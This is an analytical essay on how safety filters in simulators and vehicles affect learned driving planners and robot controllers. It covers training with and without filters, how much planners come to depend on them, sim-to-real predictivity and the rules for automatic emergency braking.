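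The unit of measurement can also change c. The layer in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) corrects a planner's path before the car carries it out. With the same settings, it reduced collisions for all three planners in the study. With one planner, VAD, collisions on 220 routes fell 17%, from 117 to 97. Collisions per kilometer fell more, by 31%, from 8.19 to 5.62, because the car got further along its routes before failing. Either figure could serve as the layer's net effect, but comparing the 17% for one planner with a per-kilometer figure for another would make an interaction appear where there is none.

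### The ring road with a weaker safety layer

The formula describes a single car. When every car has a safeguard, one car's hard braking endangers the car behind it, so some of the harm may appear in another car's record. Qi and Guan's ring road is a good place to look for this effect because each of its 22 language-model drivers follows another. The researchers ran the fleet once with each of three versions of its safety layer, using the same random seed.

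| Safety layer | Collisions | Standard deviation of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 2.11 m/s |
| Soft | 84 | 1.98 m/s |
| Minimal | 7,848 | 3.00 m/s |

According to the study's supplement, in normal driving the full layer converts the speed change that the model outputs into an acceleration, smooths it and limits braking to 2.5 m/s², or up to 8 m/s² when the car is closing on a nearby leader. Separate rules cover starting off at low speed. If the gap is below 2.5 m and shrinking, the IDM car-following model can override this with stronger braking. In an emergency, such as a time to collision below 2 s, the layer drops the smoothing so that the car can brake at up to 8 m/s² at once. A "hard wall" limits the car's speed to 0.5 m/s when the gap falls below 0.2 m.

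The supplement names the other two versions "soft" and "minimal" and states that the experiment removed the hard wall, but it doesn't list which other rules each version kept. Readers therefore can't tell which part of the layer prevented the collisions. The hard wall may have prevented many of them, and no real safeguard could copy it, because a car that reaches it at 5 m/s slows to 0.5 m/s within one step of 0.1 s, a deceleration of 45 m/s².

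The study doesn't define a collision either. If the minimal run lasted 300 s, like the main experiments, 7,848 separate collisions would mean one per car about every 0.8 s. More likely, the program counted every time step in which a car overlapped another, since the researchers count dangerous approaches this way, once per car and step. The 7,848 would then be about 12% of all car-steps in the run, and the 84 could be a single pair of cars overlapping for 8.4 s. The numbers show that the fleet depended heavily on its safety layer, but not how many crashes the layer prevented.

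The planner itself was partly responsible for how heavily it depended on the safety layer. The model was prompted never to hit the car ahead, but also to keep creeping forward when that car slowed down and not to come to a complete stop. In stop-and-go traffic, following those instructions could easily cause a collision. When the IDM drove all 22 cars, their speeds varied by less than 0.001 m/s, so a safety layer would presumably have intervened very little. Running the IDM fleet with the minimal layer would have tested this directly.

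### Does the safety layer make the waves?

Qi and Guan also argue that the layer's braking amplifies small speed differences into stop-and-go waves. In a run they cite as evidence, all the cars started at the same speed. After half a second, the models' target speeds had a standard deviation of 0.06 m/s. Once waves had formed, the cars' actual speeds had a standard deviation of about 2 m/s, more than 30 times as much.

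The researchers also traced how a wave began. In the first 5.4 s, one car's gap shrank from 5.83 to 4.35 m. The car then braked at 2.32 m/s², although the language model's target speed was still 8.33 m/s. Because the model hadn't commanded this braking, they attribute it to the safety layer.

Two further comparisons fit this account. Random noise in the acceleration of IDM cars produced much smaller speed variations than the language models did, of 0.16 to 0.37 m/s, so the models' choices weren't acting like ordinary noise. Traffic flowed freely with 10 cars on the ring and gaps of about 18.5 m, even when language models drove every car. With 22 cars and gaps of about 6 m, five language-model drivers among 17 IDM cars were enough to cause congestion in 6 of 11 runs. We would expect this difference if small errors matter only when they can use up the gap.

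These results are good evidence that the language models start the waves, but weaker evidence that the safety layer amplifies them. If the layer's braking were the main amplifier, weakening it should have reduced the variation in speed. The standard deviation of speed fell only slightly with the soft layer and rose to 3.00 m/s with the minimal one. The researchers cite this rise as a sign that the variation originates in the language models, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a run in which cars overlap thousands of times no longer resembles traffic.

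The traced wave also doesn't match the supplement's description of the layer. The IDM override is supposed to act when the gap is below 2.5 m, but the car braked with a gap of 4.35 m. Either the description is incomplete or something else braked the car. Qi and Guan also calculate that an IDM car in free-flowing traffic strongly damps a speed oscillation at the waves' frequency, passing on only about 18% of it. They concede that they haven't measured the effect in congested traffic, where the layer does most of its braking, and that they can't yet quantify what keeps the waves going.

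These results come from one language model, GLM-4-Flash, with one prompt and hand-tuned safety thresholds. With the full layer, three runs with different seeds had nearly the same average speed, so the waves don't seem to be a fluke, but nobody has repeated the collision counts for the weaker layers. A run in which all the cars share one target speed would help separate the models' contribution from the layer's, and the researchers list it as future work.

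### A safeguard fitted to its planner

If a safeguard's effect depends on the planner, engineers could design the safeguard around the planner it will work with. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a simulated three-lane highway with deliberately aggressive traffic. Every 0.75 s, their safeguard simulates the next 9 s with the planner in control and compares the result with alternatives such as braking or changing lanes. It intervenes only if an alternative is safer by a set margin and the gap ahead is already short, so it doesn't interrupt a planner that can handle a tight situation by itself.

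For comparison, the researchers used two fixed safeguards based only on the traffic situation and worst-case behavior by other drivers. One could only brake, and the other could also change lanes. They tested two planners. One followed the Gipps model, which keeps a safe distance and never changes lanes, and the other followed a more human-like model that changes lanes. They ran each combination for 15,000 rounds of up to about 30 s, using the same starting traffic for the rounds they compared.

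| Planner | Safeguard can | Collisions: fixed / adaptive | Hard brakes: fixed / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps | brake | 61 / 54 | 666 / 420 |
| Gipps | brake, change lanes | 66 / 43 | 687 / 28 |
| Human-like | brake, change lanes | 106 / 78 | 1,227 / 416 |

The middle row has the most striking result, with 43 collisions against 66 and 28 hard brakes against 687. If the two safeguards were equally good, a difference in collisions this large would arise by chance about 3 or 4 times in 100. The difference between 61 and 54 in the first row could easily be due to chance. The published table wrongly gives the fixed safeguard in the middle row 8.2 collisions per 1,000 km, but 66 collisions in 7,194 km is 9.2.

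The drop from 687 hard brakes to 28 overstates how much less the adaptive safeguard interfered. It changed lanes about 340 times, compared with about 6 for the fixed one. Counting both kinds of intervention, the total fell from about 693 to 368, or by 47%. In the first row, where the adaptive safeguard could only brake, hard brakes fell by 37%. Most of the drop in the middle row therefore came from steering, which the fixed safeguard's worst-case assumptions mostly ruled out.

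The last two rows pair two planners with two safeguards, the minimum needed to look for an interaction. Collisions show little sign of one. The adaptive safeguard had 35% fewer collisions than the fixed one with the Gipps planner and 26% fewer with the human-like planner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Gipps planner had fewer collisions than the human-like planner with either safeguard. Hard brakes do show an interaction, as switching from the fixed to the adaptive safeguard reduced them by 96% with the Gipps planner and by 66% with the human-like one. This is probably because the Gipps planner never changes lanes, so it benefits more from a safeguard that changes lanes for it.

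Cao and colleagues ran no tests without a safeguard, so c is unknown for every combination. The safeguards may even have caused some of the collisions. The surrounding cars followed one another at time gaps of only 0.3 to 0.5 s, and the researchers attribute part of the adaptive safeguard's advantage in the first row to its avoiding collisions with vehicles behind.

It is also uncertain how much fitting the adaptive safeguard to the planner contributed. This safeguard predicts other cars' movements with the same driver models that the simulator uses to move them, and it estimates each driver's settings as it goes. The fixed safeguards don't have this advantage, and a real car wouldn't either. A fairer test would keep the adaptive safeguard's method and change only the planner it is fitted to. If a safeguard fitted to the Gipps planner did worse with the human-like planner than one fitted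 to the human-like planner, the fitting would explain the difference.

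## Planners trained with the safeguard and tested without it, and the reverse

Cao and colleagues fitted a safeguard to a planner. A planner can also become fitted to a safeguard without anyone intending it, because a planner that learns by trial and error adapts to whatever happens to its commands. If a safeguard corrects those commands during training, the planner learns to drive a car that has the safeguard. If engineers later remove the safeguard, the planner may be quite different from one that trained without it.

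Researchers in reinforcement learning call a component that corrects unsafe commands a safety filter or a shield. It has the same effect on learning whether it is a simulator's safety check or a safeguard on the real vehicle.

### Four combinations

| | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the filter | How well does the system work as built? | How much does the planner depend on the filter? |
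| Trained without the filter | What happens when engineers add a filter to a finished planner? | How well does the planner drive by itself? |

If a paper says only that the checks were off during testing, readers can't tell which question in the right-hand column it answers. It is also easy to answer the wrong one by accident. Flow's default speed mode enforces the safe speed, so someone who trains a policy with the defaults and then tests it in "aggressive" mode is measuring dependence. If that policy collides often, the training method may still be good, because it might have produced a careful driver if the check had been off from the start.

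### Three ways to correct a command

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts filters by what they do with an unsafe action. In action masking, the planner can choose only from safe actions, as with the highway study's lane-change mask. (This differs from masking a planner's errors.) In action replacement, the filter swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which it either picks at random or takes from a fail-safe controller. In action projection, the filter chooses the safe action closest to the one the planner proposed.

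In the earlier car-following example, the ego vehicle drives at 14 m/s and the safe speed is about 11.5 m/s. With SUMO's default limits on braking and acceleration, it can reach any speed from 9.5 to 16.6 m/s within a second. If an untrained planner tries speeds in that range at random, about 72% of its commands will be unsafe.

| Method | A command of 14 m/s | Speeds the car drives in early training |
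|---|---|---|
| Masking | not available | whatever the planner picks between 9.5 and 11.5 m/s |
| Replacement, random | becomes any speed from 9.5 to 11.5 m/s | spread evenly from 9.5 to 11.5 m/s |
| Replacement, fail-safe braking | becomes 9.5 m/s | 9.5 m/s about 72% of the time |
| Projection | becomes 11.5 m/s | 11.5 m/s about 72% of the time |

SUMO's safe-speed check is a form of projection, since it cuts a command to the nearest speed it calculates to be safe. A team that trains a planner in SUMO with the checks on is therefore using action projection, even if the team doesn't use that term. Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that projection often puts the system at the edge of what is safe, which leaves few safe actions for the next step. Similarly, a car that always drives at exactly its safe speed has no spare distance.

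### What the planner gets credit for

After each step, the learning algorithm stores what the planner did, what happened and how much reward followed. When a filter has changed the command, the programmer has to decide which action to store. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options. If the planner commanded 14 m/s and the car drove at 11.5, the program can store:

- the command of 14 m/s with the reward for driving at 11.5;
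- the same, minus a penalty for the intervention;
- the executed speed of 11.5 m/s with its reward;
- both the penalized command and the executed speed, as two separate entries.

Training with the filter can teach a planner to rely on it. The filter reduces commands of 12, 14 and 16 m/s to the same 11.5 m/s, so they all earn the same reward and nothing in the data favors the lowest. If the reward increases with speed, the planner even has a reason to aim too high, because learning algorithms randomly vary commands in order to explore. A planner that aims for 11.5 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s will average only about 11.3 m/s, because the filter lowers the commands above 11.5 and leaves the rest alone. A planner that aims for 14 m/s gets 11.5 nearly every time, but would drive at 14 without the filter.

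A penalty removes this incentive if it is large enough. A common choice is a weight α times the square of the correction, here α × 2.5² = 6.25α. *FAITH* (2026) deliberately omits this penalty and every other safety term from the planner's reward, so that safety never competes with the task. The planner adapts to interventions only through their effect on its progress, and the researchers evaluate the planner and filter together.

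Storing the executed speed teaches the planner the value of driving at 11.5 m/s but nothing about driving at 14 m/s. Whether this works depends on the learning algorithm. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions chosen by another driver, while on-policy ones assume that the current planner chose every action. Krasowski and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum, using projection and storing the executed action. With PPO, an on-policy algorithm, the filter still changed 76% of the finished controller's actions. With TD3, an off-policy one, it changed practically none. PPO also needed practically no corrections when the program stored the original command, even without a penalty. This last result offers limited reassurance about driving, because a planner can save time by pushing against its safety limits, while a controller gains nothing by doing so with a balanced pendulum.

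The main comparison used a simulated drone that had to hold its position, with five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. Random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking and relied less on the filter. For both replacement and projection, adding a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. The controllers with a filter never broke a safety limit, while those trained and tested without one still did after training. These results cover the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table, so they don't show how a controller trained with a filter behaves once the filter is removed.

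Action masking leaves a different gap in the planner's training data. Many planners estimate a value for each action and pick the action with the highest value. If the mask always blocks an action in a certain situation, the planner has no data on what the action leads to there, and its estimate is extrapolated from other situations. Without the mask, that estimate may be the highest, and the planner would then pick the action. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a remedy for a two-player version of the game Snake. The program gives the agent a penalty of 100 points for each action the shield blocks, the same as for losing the game, so the agent learns that these actions are bad without trying them.

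### Driving planners that have never crashed

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) used action masking in SUMO to train networks to turn at a junction without signs. The car started from a standstill and could wait or set off with an acceleration of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s². A separate module predicted where every car would be until the turn was complete and blocked any action that might lead to an overlap.

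Training took 20,000 simulated turns and produced no collisions, even in the first few hundred, when the network had learned very little. The mask must therefore be the main reason, perhaps with some help from the other cars' braking. A collision count could not have shown whether the network learned anything, so the researchers measured how close the car came to others and how long it made them brake. Both improved with training.

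Neither reward function penalized collisions. One network earned a point for completing the turn and lost 0.1 points for every time step in which another car was braking. The other earned more the further it stayed from other cars. Without the mask, the second network would probably cope better, because it had learned that close passes score badly. The first often pulled out close behind a passing car, which its reward function didn't penalize if that car didn't brake. This is a guess, because Isele and colleagues report no test without the mask.

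The highway planner in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) has an even clearer gap in its experience. It uses a table of safe distances to decide which of four actions the car may take: speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lanes. If the main network picks a forbidden action, the system turns to a second network that lacks that action and then, if necessary, to a third with only two actions. According to the published algorithm, the program stores each experience only for the network whose action the car carried out. The main network therefore gets no feedback on its rejected proposals, which the car would carry out if the table were removed.

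Other planners do seem to learn from being corrected. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a planner learned to control a drifting car while a filter adjusted the curvature of its path. The filter made large corrections early in training and smaller ones as the planner improved. This suggests the planner came to need the filter less, but only in the situations the filtered car got into. Even a small correction can matter a great deal if it comes at the right moment.

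### The same controllers with the filter on and off

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) ran the best direct test, in *Safety Filtering While Training*. They trained controllers to fly a simulated drone along a figure-eight in 5 seconds. The drone earned up to one point at each of 250 time steps for staying close to the path. A safety filter predicted the drone's motion 20 steps ahead. If a command would leave the drone with no safe way to continue, the filter changed the command as little as possible. The researchers trained each version of the controller five times and tested it from 100 starting points, with and without the filter.

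| Training | Penalty | Score, filter on | Score, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | none | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Without filter | 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| With filter | corrections, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| With filter | corrections, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| With filter | corrections, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| With filter | corrections, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The controller that scored highest in the complete system, at α = 1, lost 85% of its score when the researchers removed the filter. The controller at α = 0.1 scored 11.2 without the filter, about what a drone would earn by following the path perfectly for 0.2 seconds and then flying away. Anyone who chose a controller from the last column would have rejected both, although they worked well in the system they had trained for. With the filter on, the scores differ little compared with their spread of about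 ±14, so α = 1 may not be the best setting, but the drop without the filter is far too large to be due to chance.

Raising α to 10 prevented the collapse and lowered the score with the filter on by only 3.4 points. Training with a filter therefore does not inevitably create dependence on it. But the scores behind the 210.7 average varied widely, with a spread of ±50.0 without the filter and ±14.0 with it, and some of the test flights presumably still went badly.

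The score also measures how closely the drone followed the path, not how safely it flew. The researchers set the position limits 5% inside the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break them. This helps explain why the controllers trained without a filter scored higher when it was off. Without the filter, every controller sometimes broke the safety limits, even those with large penalties, but none did with it. A driving study that reported only travel times would also fail to show whether the cars drove safely.

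The two kinds of training differed in more than the filter. The controllers trained with the filter also started every training flight from a state it had certified as safe, while the others could start in states with no safe way out. Part of the filter-trained controllers' collapse may come from never having practiced recovery. This makes little difference to the planner's dependence on the filter, because a filter that works well keeps the planner away from such states anyway.

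An experiment with simpler agents suggests that how the filter is removed also matters. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents moved around six small grid worlds in which they could see only part of their surroundings. Some lost their filter, called a shield, after 1,000 episodes and kept learning without it. Others had the shield applied less and less often, so they gradually began to experience the results of their own mistakes.

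| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Agents whose shield disappeared suddenly ended up with about half as many violations as agents that never had one, although the researchers had warned that they would be "overly reliant" on it. These agents had a chance to adapt after losing the shield, unlike the drone controllers or a planner that goes straight from training with the checks on to a test with them off.

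Engineers can also train a planner to imitate the filter. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) does this with artificial situations, many of them close to a collision, in which the filter supplies the correct action. A planner protected by a filter rarely encounters near-collisions, so it makes sense to add them artificially. The researchers then ran each finished policy for 100 episodes without the filter. Among the policies that controlled acceleration, only two collided in the training scenes, and both had been trained without this step.

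### What a failure without the filter means

If a planner trained with a filter fails without it, the result shows how much the planner depends on the filter, but the complete system may still be safe. In the formula for the whole system, *a* would be large, but *c* might be close to 1.

There are good arguments for letting a planner depend on its filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a planner trained with a filter can perform as well as the best possible safe planner, provided it keeps the same filter afterwards. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls using the same filter in training and deployment "critical", because the planner learns to choose actions that the filter won't need to override. On this view, the planner may do badly when tested alone, but nobody intends to deploy it without the filter.

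The proof requires a filter that prevents every violation and blocks no more than it has to, and few driving safeguards come close to doing either. The researchers note that the standard way of computing such a filter exactly doesn't work beyond six continuous variables, and Yan and colleagues' planner needs 25 just to describe the ego vehicle and four cars around it. The proof also depends on the filter staying the same between training and use. If a team trains with SUMO's safe-speed check and then builds a car with an ordinary emergency brake, poor results with the checks off are a serious warning, because the brake will act much later than the check did.

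### Adding a safeguard to a finished planner

Training and testing with the checks off avoids this kind of dependence, but it creates another problem if the car later gets a safeguard. Suppose a highway planner has learned to drive with braking of at most 2 m/s², like the one in the highway study. It is changing lanes at 21 m/s when an emergency brake slows the car at 9 m/s² for one second. The car is now between two lanes at 12 m/s, with faster traffic coming up behind. Without the emergency brake, the planner would have needed 4.5 seconds to slow down that much, so it may never have encountered this situation in training. If it accelerates toward its usual speed, the emergency brake may activate again.

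Control engineers call this back-and-forth "chattering." In the drone experiment by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, controllers trained with neither a filter nor a penalty flew jerkily when the filter was on. By the researchers' measure, their commands changed more than twice as fast as those of the controllers trained with the filter at α = 1. They also scored about 10% lower than they had without the filter, though some of that loss comes from staying within the limits.

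Flights with a real drone showed a larger effect. With the filter on, the controller trained without a filter or penalty scored 263.5 out of 375, while the one trained with the filter at α = 1 scored 316.1. A third controller, also trained without the filter but penalized for breaking the limits, scored 311.7, so most of the first controller's disadvantage came from not having learned the limits. A driving planner that has learned to avoid collisions should likewise need less intervention from an emergency brake.

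In the Snake experiment, the difference was much greater. The researchers trained one simple agent with the shield and another without it, then had each play 100 games with the shield on. The agent trained with the shield won 96 games, and the other won 54. Here, too, the missing shield may not fully explain the difference. The agents could detect only the distance to the next apple, not the other snake. The agent trained without the shield lost 100 points whenever it lost a game, often for reasons it couldn't detect, and this probably distorted what it learned about apples. The agent trained with the shield never lost a training game through a collision.

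How well a planner copes with a safeguard it wasn't trained with also depends on how the safeguard intervenes. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) compares two filters for robot arms that had learned from human demonstrations. One pushed the arm away from people, often into positions the demonstrations had never covered, and the arm struggled to recover. The other only slowed the arm along its planned path. In simulation, the task success rate was 51% higher with the second filter. Emergency braking resembles the second filter because it keeps the car on its path. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a robot arm can pause without changing much around it, while traffic keeps moving when a car brakes.

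A filter that rarely intervenes may cause no trouble for a planner that trained without it. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), researchers added the same filter to a good and a poor robot policy, neither of which had trained with it. The poor policy spilled the contents of a bag in 73.4% of runs without the filter and did better with it. The good policy worked with the filter, which did not intervene unnecessarily.

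The driving results so far are also fairly encouraging. Vitelli and colleagues' fallback layer greatly reduced collisions even though their planner had learned from human drivers, who had no such layer. The car made slower progress with the layer, perhaps partly because the planner hadn't been trained with its interruptions. Terrosi and colleagues' experiment can't reveal such effects because it used recorded actions, so the planner never had to respond to the safeguard's braking.

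### Language models and what the prompt says

A language model that has never trained in the simulator can't have learned to rely on its checks in this way, since driving there doesn't change the model's parameters. But developers can tell the model in its prompt whether a safeguard exists. A model told about an emergency brake might accept smaller gaps, or the mention of a brake might make it drive more carefully.

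No published test seems to have changed only this part of the prompt. *SARAD* has the components for such a test, because its collision predictor can override the language model. In the published prompt, the researchers tell the model to avoid collisions first and drive fast second, but don't mention the predictor. Their comparison of versions with and without a predictor doesn't settle the question either, because they trained each version separately and show only one training run for each, so the versions differ in what they learned as well as in their protection.

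A planner's memory can bring the problem back even if the prompt doesn't mention a safeguard. SARAD saves about 20% of its collision-free moments and later adds similar ones to the model's prompt as examples. Suppose the model decides to accelerate into a short gap and the predictor makes the car brake instead. If the program saves the model's decision with the harmless outcome, the memory will contain an example of reckless driving that apparently went well. If it saves the braking, the example will be good. The published description doesn't make clear which it saves. An evaluator who switches the checks off for such a planner should also find out whether they were on when the memory was recorded.

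## Whether the safeguard exists where the vehicle will drive

A planner's dependence on a safeguard is a problem only if the safeguard is missing or less effective on the road. SUMO's checks exist only in the simulator, but the real vehicle may have a similar safeguard. The right test setting therefore depends on whether that vehicle would carry out an unsafe command, brake late, or reject the command much as SUMO would.

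### Predictive validity

A simulator's predictive validity is how well its results forecast results in deployment. Suppose three planners collide in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated runs and in 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% of real drives. The simulator overstates every rate by a factor of ten but ranks the planners correctly. The ranking is enough for a developer choosing the best planner, but a regulator deciding whether any of them is safe enough needs accurate rates.

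Researchers usually measure predictive validity by testing the same systems in simulation and in reality and correlating the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that the scores lie exactly on a rising line, as in the example above, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a study of robot controllers, describes this measure as unstable when the systems have similar real success rates, and rank measures as better for choosing between systems. One rank measure penalizes each wrongly ordered pair by the gap in their real performance, so misordering two nearly equal planners adds only a small penalty.

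This kind of comparison is slow for cars because crashes are so rare. Indoor robots fail far more often, and their failures do little damage, so they provide better direct evidence about a single simulator setting.

### No counterpart: robots that slide along walls

In Habitat, a simulator for indoor robots, a robot that drives into a wall can slide along it instead of stopping. Although sliding acts after contact and so isn't strictly a safety check, it also masks errors, and a real robot can't rely on it.

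In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues measured how sliding affects how well simulated results predict real ones. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a room in three layouts and scanned each layout to build a virtual copy. Nine trained controllers then steered a small wheeled robot along the same routes in the real room and the virtual one. The real-room tests took 405 runs and about 40 hours.

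With sliding on, all but one of the controllers reached the goal in nearly every simulated run, while their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. When the simulated robot instead stopped on contact, as the real one did, the correlation rose to 0.844. The researchers also tried adding random errors to the robot's movements, but the best setting had none, like the original, so turning sliding off accounts for the whole change.

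The researchers also used a score that is 1 for reaching the goal by the shortest route, lower for detours and 0 for failure. The table shows four of the nine controllers.

| Controller | Real robot | Simulated, sliding | Simulated, stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera, more noise in training | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Depth camera, less noise in training | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Color camera, more noise in training | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
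| Depth estimated from color, trained with sliding | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

With sliding on, the third controller scores higher in simulation than the second, although it did much worse on the real robot. Turning sliding off puts the two in the right order and gets both scores nearly right, but it underestimates the fourth controller's score by 0.14. Across all 36 pairs of controllers, turning sliding off reduced the number in the wrong order from 9 to 5.

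Kadian and colleagues blame the poor predictions largely on controllers that had learned to exploit sliding, for instance by cutting corners along a wall. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the third controller in the table had trained without sliding and still gained 0.27 points when the test allowed it. A lenient simulator can therefore raise the score of a system that never learned to exploit it.

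Nine controllers in one room are a small sample, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18 and from about 0.41 to 0.97 for 0.844. The improvement is plausible mainly because its cause is clear. A later study of robot vision, *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), found an even larger change in correlation, from −0.475 with a standard set of simulated tasks to 0.895 with simulations built to match the real experiments. The negative correlation means that systems with higher simulated scores tended to do worse in reality. However, the matched simulations differed from the standard tasks in more than one setting, so this result can't show which difference mattered.

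Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested sliding on newer agents that follow written directions through scanned buildings. An agent succeeds if it stops within 3 m of the goal. They ran six published agents on the same 1,839 tasks with sliding and with blocking, which rejects any forward step into an obstacle. They also ran five of the agents with blocking and a guard, a small program that vetoes a forward step if the depth cameras show an obstacle or the same step has failed before. The guard then turns the agent toward a clear path.

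| Agent | Success, sliding | Success, blocking | Success, blocking with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% | 60.7% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% | 57.4% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | 52.2% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | 50.1% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | 24.7% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | – |

With sliding on, between 38.5% and 56.8% of each agent's successes included at least one collision. When the researchers blocked sliding, 44 to 91% of these successes turned into failures, depending on the agent. So did 11 to 42% of the successes without a collision, even though sliding should make no difference when the agent touches nothing. These runs probably failed because small differences between runs can grow until the agent takes another route. If so, such differences also caused some of the failures in the collision group, and blocking sliding caused somewhat less than the full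 44 to 91%.

The ranking also depends on the setting. OmniNav ranks first with sliding but third with blocking, partly because it gives up after 25 decisions without progress. With blocking and the guard, it ranks first again, and the five agents that used the guard are in the same order as with sliding. A developer relying on the sliding test would therefore have picked the right agent for a robot with such a guard, at least among these five, but the wrong one for a robot without it.

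Sliding also hides the guard's benefit from anyone who looks only at success rates. In the usual setting, with sliding on, the guard changed success rates by less than one percentage point, but with blocking it raised them by 6.9 to 29.3 points.

Pham and colleagues did not test the guard or the agents on a physical robot, so it is unknown which column best predicts real performance. Blocking is closer to what a robot with bump sensors does, but it is still lenient, because a blocked agent can press against a wall hundreds of times without damaging itself or the wall.

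### A weaker counterpart: automatic emergency braking

Most new cars have automatic emergency braking, which is a real counterpart to SUMO's safe-speed check but much weaker. The table compares the check with City Safety, the system in Volvo's 2017 XC90. Its figures come from the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated a fatal crash involving that model.

| | SUMO's safe-speed check | Volvo's City Safety, 2017 |
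|---|---|---|
| Information about other road users | exact positions and speeds | estimates from radar and a camera |
| Speed range for cars ahead | any speed | prevents collisions up to a 31 mph speed difference, softens them above that |
| Speed range for pedestrians | any speed | up to 43 mph |
| Sensor errors | none | possible |

SUMO also brakes earlier than City Safety. Under SUMO's safe-speed formula, a car driving at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) toward a stationary one starts braking about 67 m away, or 3.3 s before it would hit. In a simulation of the fatal crash, at nearly the same speed, City Safety began to brake 1.4 s before impact.

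Real systems have good reason to wait before braking, because three seconds before a possible collision the driver may still be about to brake or steer, and a pedestrian near the road may be about to stop. A system that braked every time would often do so unnecessarily. SUMO avoids much of this problem because it has the exact position of everything in the simulation, though it can't predict with certainty what other road users will do next.

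The best evidence on how many crashes emergency braking prevents comes from a partnership of carmakers and the US road safety regulator. The partnership combined equipment records with police crash reports, covering 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, according to *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), published by the nonprofit MITRE. Emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. It reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside motor vehicles by only 9%, according to MITRE's summary of the study (2025).

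These figures help show which simulator setting is more realistic. The poor planner from the earlier example collides in 4% of runs with the checks off. Suppose SUMO's checks would prevent 99% of those collisions.

| Protection | Share prevented | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (checks off) | 0% | 4% |
| Emergency brake, at the pedestrian figure | 9% | 3.6% |
| Emergency brake, at the rear-end figure | 52% | 1.9% |
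| SUMO's checks | 99% | 0.04% |

If the planner's collisions were all rear-end ones, the test with the checks off would overstate the real car's collision rate by about a factor of two, while the test with them on would understate it by a factor of almost 50. For collisions with pedestrians, the test with the checks off would be nearly right. So for a car whose only safeguard is an ordinary emergency brake, testing with the checks off predicts the collision rate better, and it errs by overstating the rate unless the brake itself causes many crashes.

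The percentages describe cars with human drivers, so they may not carry over to a planner. They also come from police reports, so a brake that turns a serious crash into a light bump may count as having prevented the crash, while SUMO would record a collision either way.

### What the rules require of emergency brakes

The counterpart is weaker in some cars than in others. Twenty carmakers have met a voluntary pledge to fit emergency braking to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the US, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). But the pledge only requires the system to reduce speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that approaches the target at 25 mph and hits it at 15 mph would pass. IIHS adds that many current systems do much better.

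A 2024 US rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is far stricter. It requires emergency braking that also works for pedestrians, in daylight and darkness. The system must prevent collisions with other vehicles at up to 62 mph, and it must intervene at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

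The carmakers' trade group asked a court to overturn the rule and called its 62 mph requirement unrealistic, according to Shepardson (2025) in *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates*. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's head said in the announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Early tests of 2025 models had shown that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

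The regulator also asked for data on false alarms and the risks of unexpected braking. These data would help evaluators estimate *h*, the share of runs in which a safeguard causes a new collision, in the formula a(1 − c) + h. SUMO can't supply a realistic value for *h*, because its check never mistakes a shadow or a road sign for an obstacle.

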